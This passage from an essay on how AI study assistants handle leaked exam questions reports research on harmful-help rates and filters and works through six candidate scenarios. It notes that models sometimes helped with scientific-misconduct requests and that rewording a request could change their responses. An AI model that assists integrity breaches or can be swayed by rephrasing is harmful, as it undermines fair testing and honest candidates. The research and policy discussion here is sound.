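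The 80.3 per cent figure also doesn't show that the models should have refused more often. If a student hides her plan to hand in an explanation as her own work, a model that assumes good intentions will help her, as OpenAI recommends. The test counts this as a failure, but a model that always passed it would also have to turn away students who sent the same words with honest intentions.

Park and colleagues tried several ways of reducing harmful help on a sample of 260 scenarios. Telling the models that they were educational assistants reduced the rate of harmful help from 41.8 to 37.9 per cent. Adding safety instructions and a list of educational risks reduced it to 23 per cent, and the best filter reduced it to 11.7 per cent. These figures count only harmful help, so a filter that refused everything would reduce the rate to zero. A company considering such a filter would also need to know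 how often it refused honest students.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that models could recognise breaches of research integrity when asked to look for them, but sometimes helped with the same requests. Rewording a request could change the model's response. Telling models to consider the norms of responsible research before answering made them refuse more of these requests.

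A similar instruction might help with openly improper requests, such as preparing stolen exam questions for sale. It couldn't help a model identify an unlabelled live question, because the request would contain no sign of anything improper.

### Teaching the topic instead

An assistant that declines to work on a recalled question can still teach the subject. If a candidate says a question about a swollen tongue came from last week's exam, the assistant could explain the main side effects of each class of blood-pressure drug. It could then ask which drug would explain a painful, swollen big toe in a man who started a new tablet a month ago. The answer is hydrochlorothiazide, which can cause gout. This teaches the candidate something she will need at work without rewriting the live question.

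Teaching the material around every question in a recall file wouldn't remove the candidate's unfair advantage. Suppose all 40 questions in her file will appear on her exam. If she only memorises the answers, she can expect 136 marks, about 15 more than she deserves for her knowledge of the field. If the assistant instead teaches her 25 points around each question, or 1,000 in all, she will know 68 per cent of the field and deserve 136 marks, but she can expect about 148 because she will still know the 40 leaked answers.

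Her advantage has fallen only from about 15 marks to 12, but she now knows enough to have a good chance of passing honestly, which she wouldn't if the assistant had refused. The assistant should choose the topics from the blueprint instead of the file, so that the plan is equally useful to someone who has never seen a recalled question.

An assistant can also warn instead of refusing, but it should do so sparingly. A candidate who mentions questions a friend remembered from the exam may not know that she could be banned, so a sentence about the exam body's rules helps her. The same warning after every practice question would irritate candidates, and they would soon stop reading it.

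### Six requests

Suppose a candidate sends a screenshot from a question bank and asks why her answer was wrong. The assistant should help, preferably by asking how she chose her answer before explaining the right one, because screenshots are an ordinary part of studying. The screenshot could have come from a live exam, and even a commercial bank may contain questions copied from the real one, as PMBR's did, but neither she nor the assistant can check the bank's sources. The assistant should stop if she says she is taking the exam now.

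An accounting candidate asks for 20 new CPA questions on a topic from the exam blueprint. Nothing in the request suggests that leaked exam questions are involved, and the main risk is that some of the new questions will be wrong or use an out-of-date tax rule. The assistant should write them, say which year's rules it used, and tell her to check surprising answers against an official source.

Another candidate pastes in 40 questions that a friend remembers from yesterday's Step 1 and asks for the correct answers. A reasonable argument for helping is that, with a pool of 2,000 questions, her friend's 40 would raise her chance of passing only slightly, and she could look up the answers herself.

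But she has said where the questions came from, so the assistant can decline without the risk of refusing an honest candidate. Working through them could also involve her further in a breach that might get her banned. The assistant should decline to answer or rewrite the 40 questions, explain why in a sentence or two, and offer a study plan based on the blueprint. If she then asks which drugs can make the tongue swell, it should tell her. That information is in standard textbooks, and withholding it would make her a worse doctor without protecting the exam.

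An assistant should refuse to help someone who has just taken an exam reconstruct its questions for sale, even if he says that the memories are his own and that he wrote the notes himself. It would be filling gaps in questions still in use, for an unknown number of buyers, in breach of the agreement he accepted and perhaps of copyright. Refusing might prevent real harm and hardly affects honest candidates. If he wants to sell practice questions, the assistant can help him write original ones from a textbook, chapter by chapter, with dated drafts that record his sources. It shouldn't let him use his memory of the exam to choose what to test.

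It is harder to decide whether to help a nurse who has bought an online list of "repeated" speaking prompts for her language exam and wants model answers to memorise. The prompts may not be in current use, and many will be on everyday subjects that any tutor might choose, such as a teacher she remembers well. Practising them aloud could improve her English whatever their source. But if the exam does use them, memorised answers could make her sound more fluent than she is, and she can't rely on memorised answers when she talks to patients.

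The assistant should therefore decline to write scripts for the list and offer a mock interview on similar subjects, with new prompts and follow-up questions. If she has already written or recorded her own answer, it can correct her grammar and pronunciation, because those corrections will help with any prompt. A complete refusal would deprive her of useful speaking practice, and the seller's claim that the prompts are leaked is weak evidence that they are. Some tutors would still refuse to work with the list because of that claim, which is also reasonable.

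In a final case, a candidate has worked through 15 questions from a file called "cardiology practice" when a friend texts her that the questions came from last month's exam. She tells the assistant and asks what to do. The assistant has already explained the answers, and she can't unlearn them. But the exam draws on a pool of 2,000 questions, so she can expect to see only one or two of the 15, and the effect on her score will probably be small.

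The assistant should stop using the leaked file and keep teaching cardiology from the blueprint. Ending the session would punish her for mentioning the file and teach her to keep quiet next time. The assistant should tell her not to forward the file and suggest that she read the exam body's rules on accidental exposure. Reporting the leak could protect other candidates, and many exam bodies accept anonymous tips. But a report in her own name could start an investigation of her, so she may want legal advice first. The decision is hers, and the assistant shouldn't contact the exam body itself.
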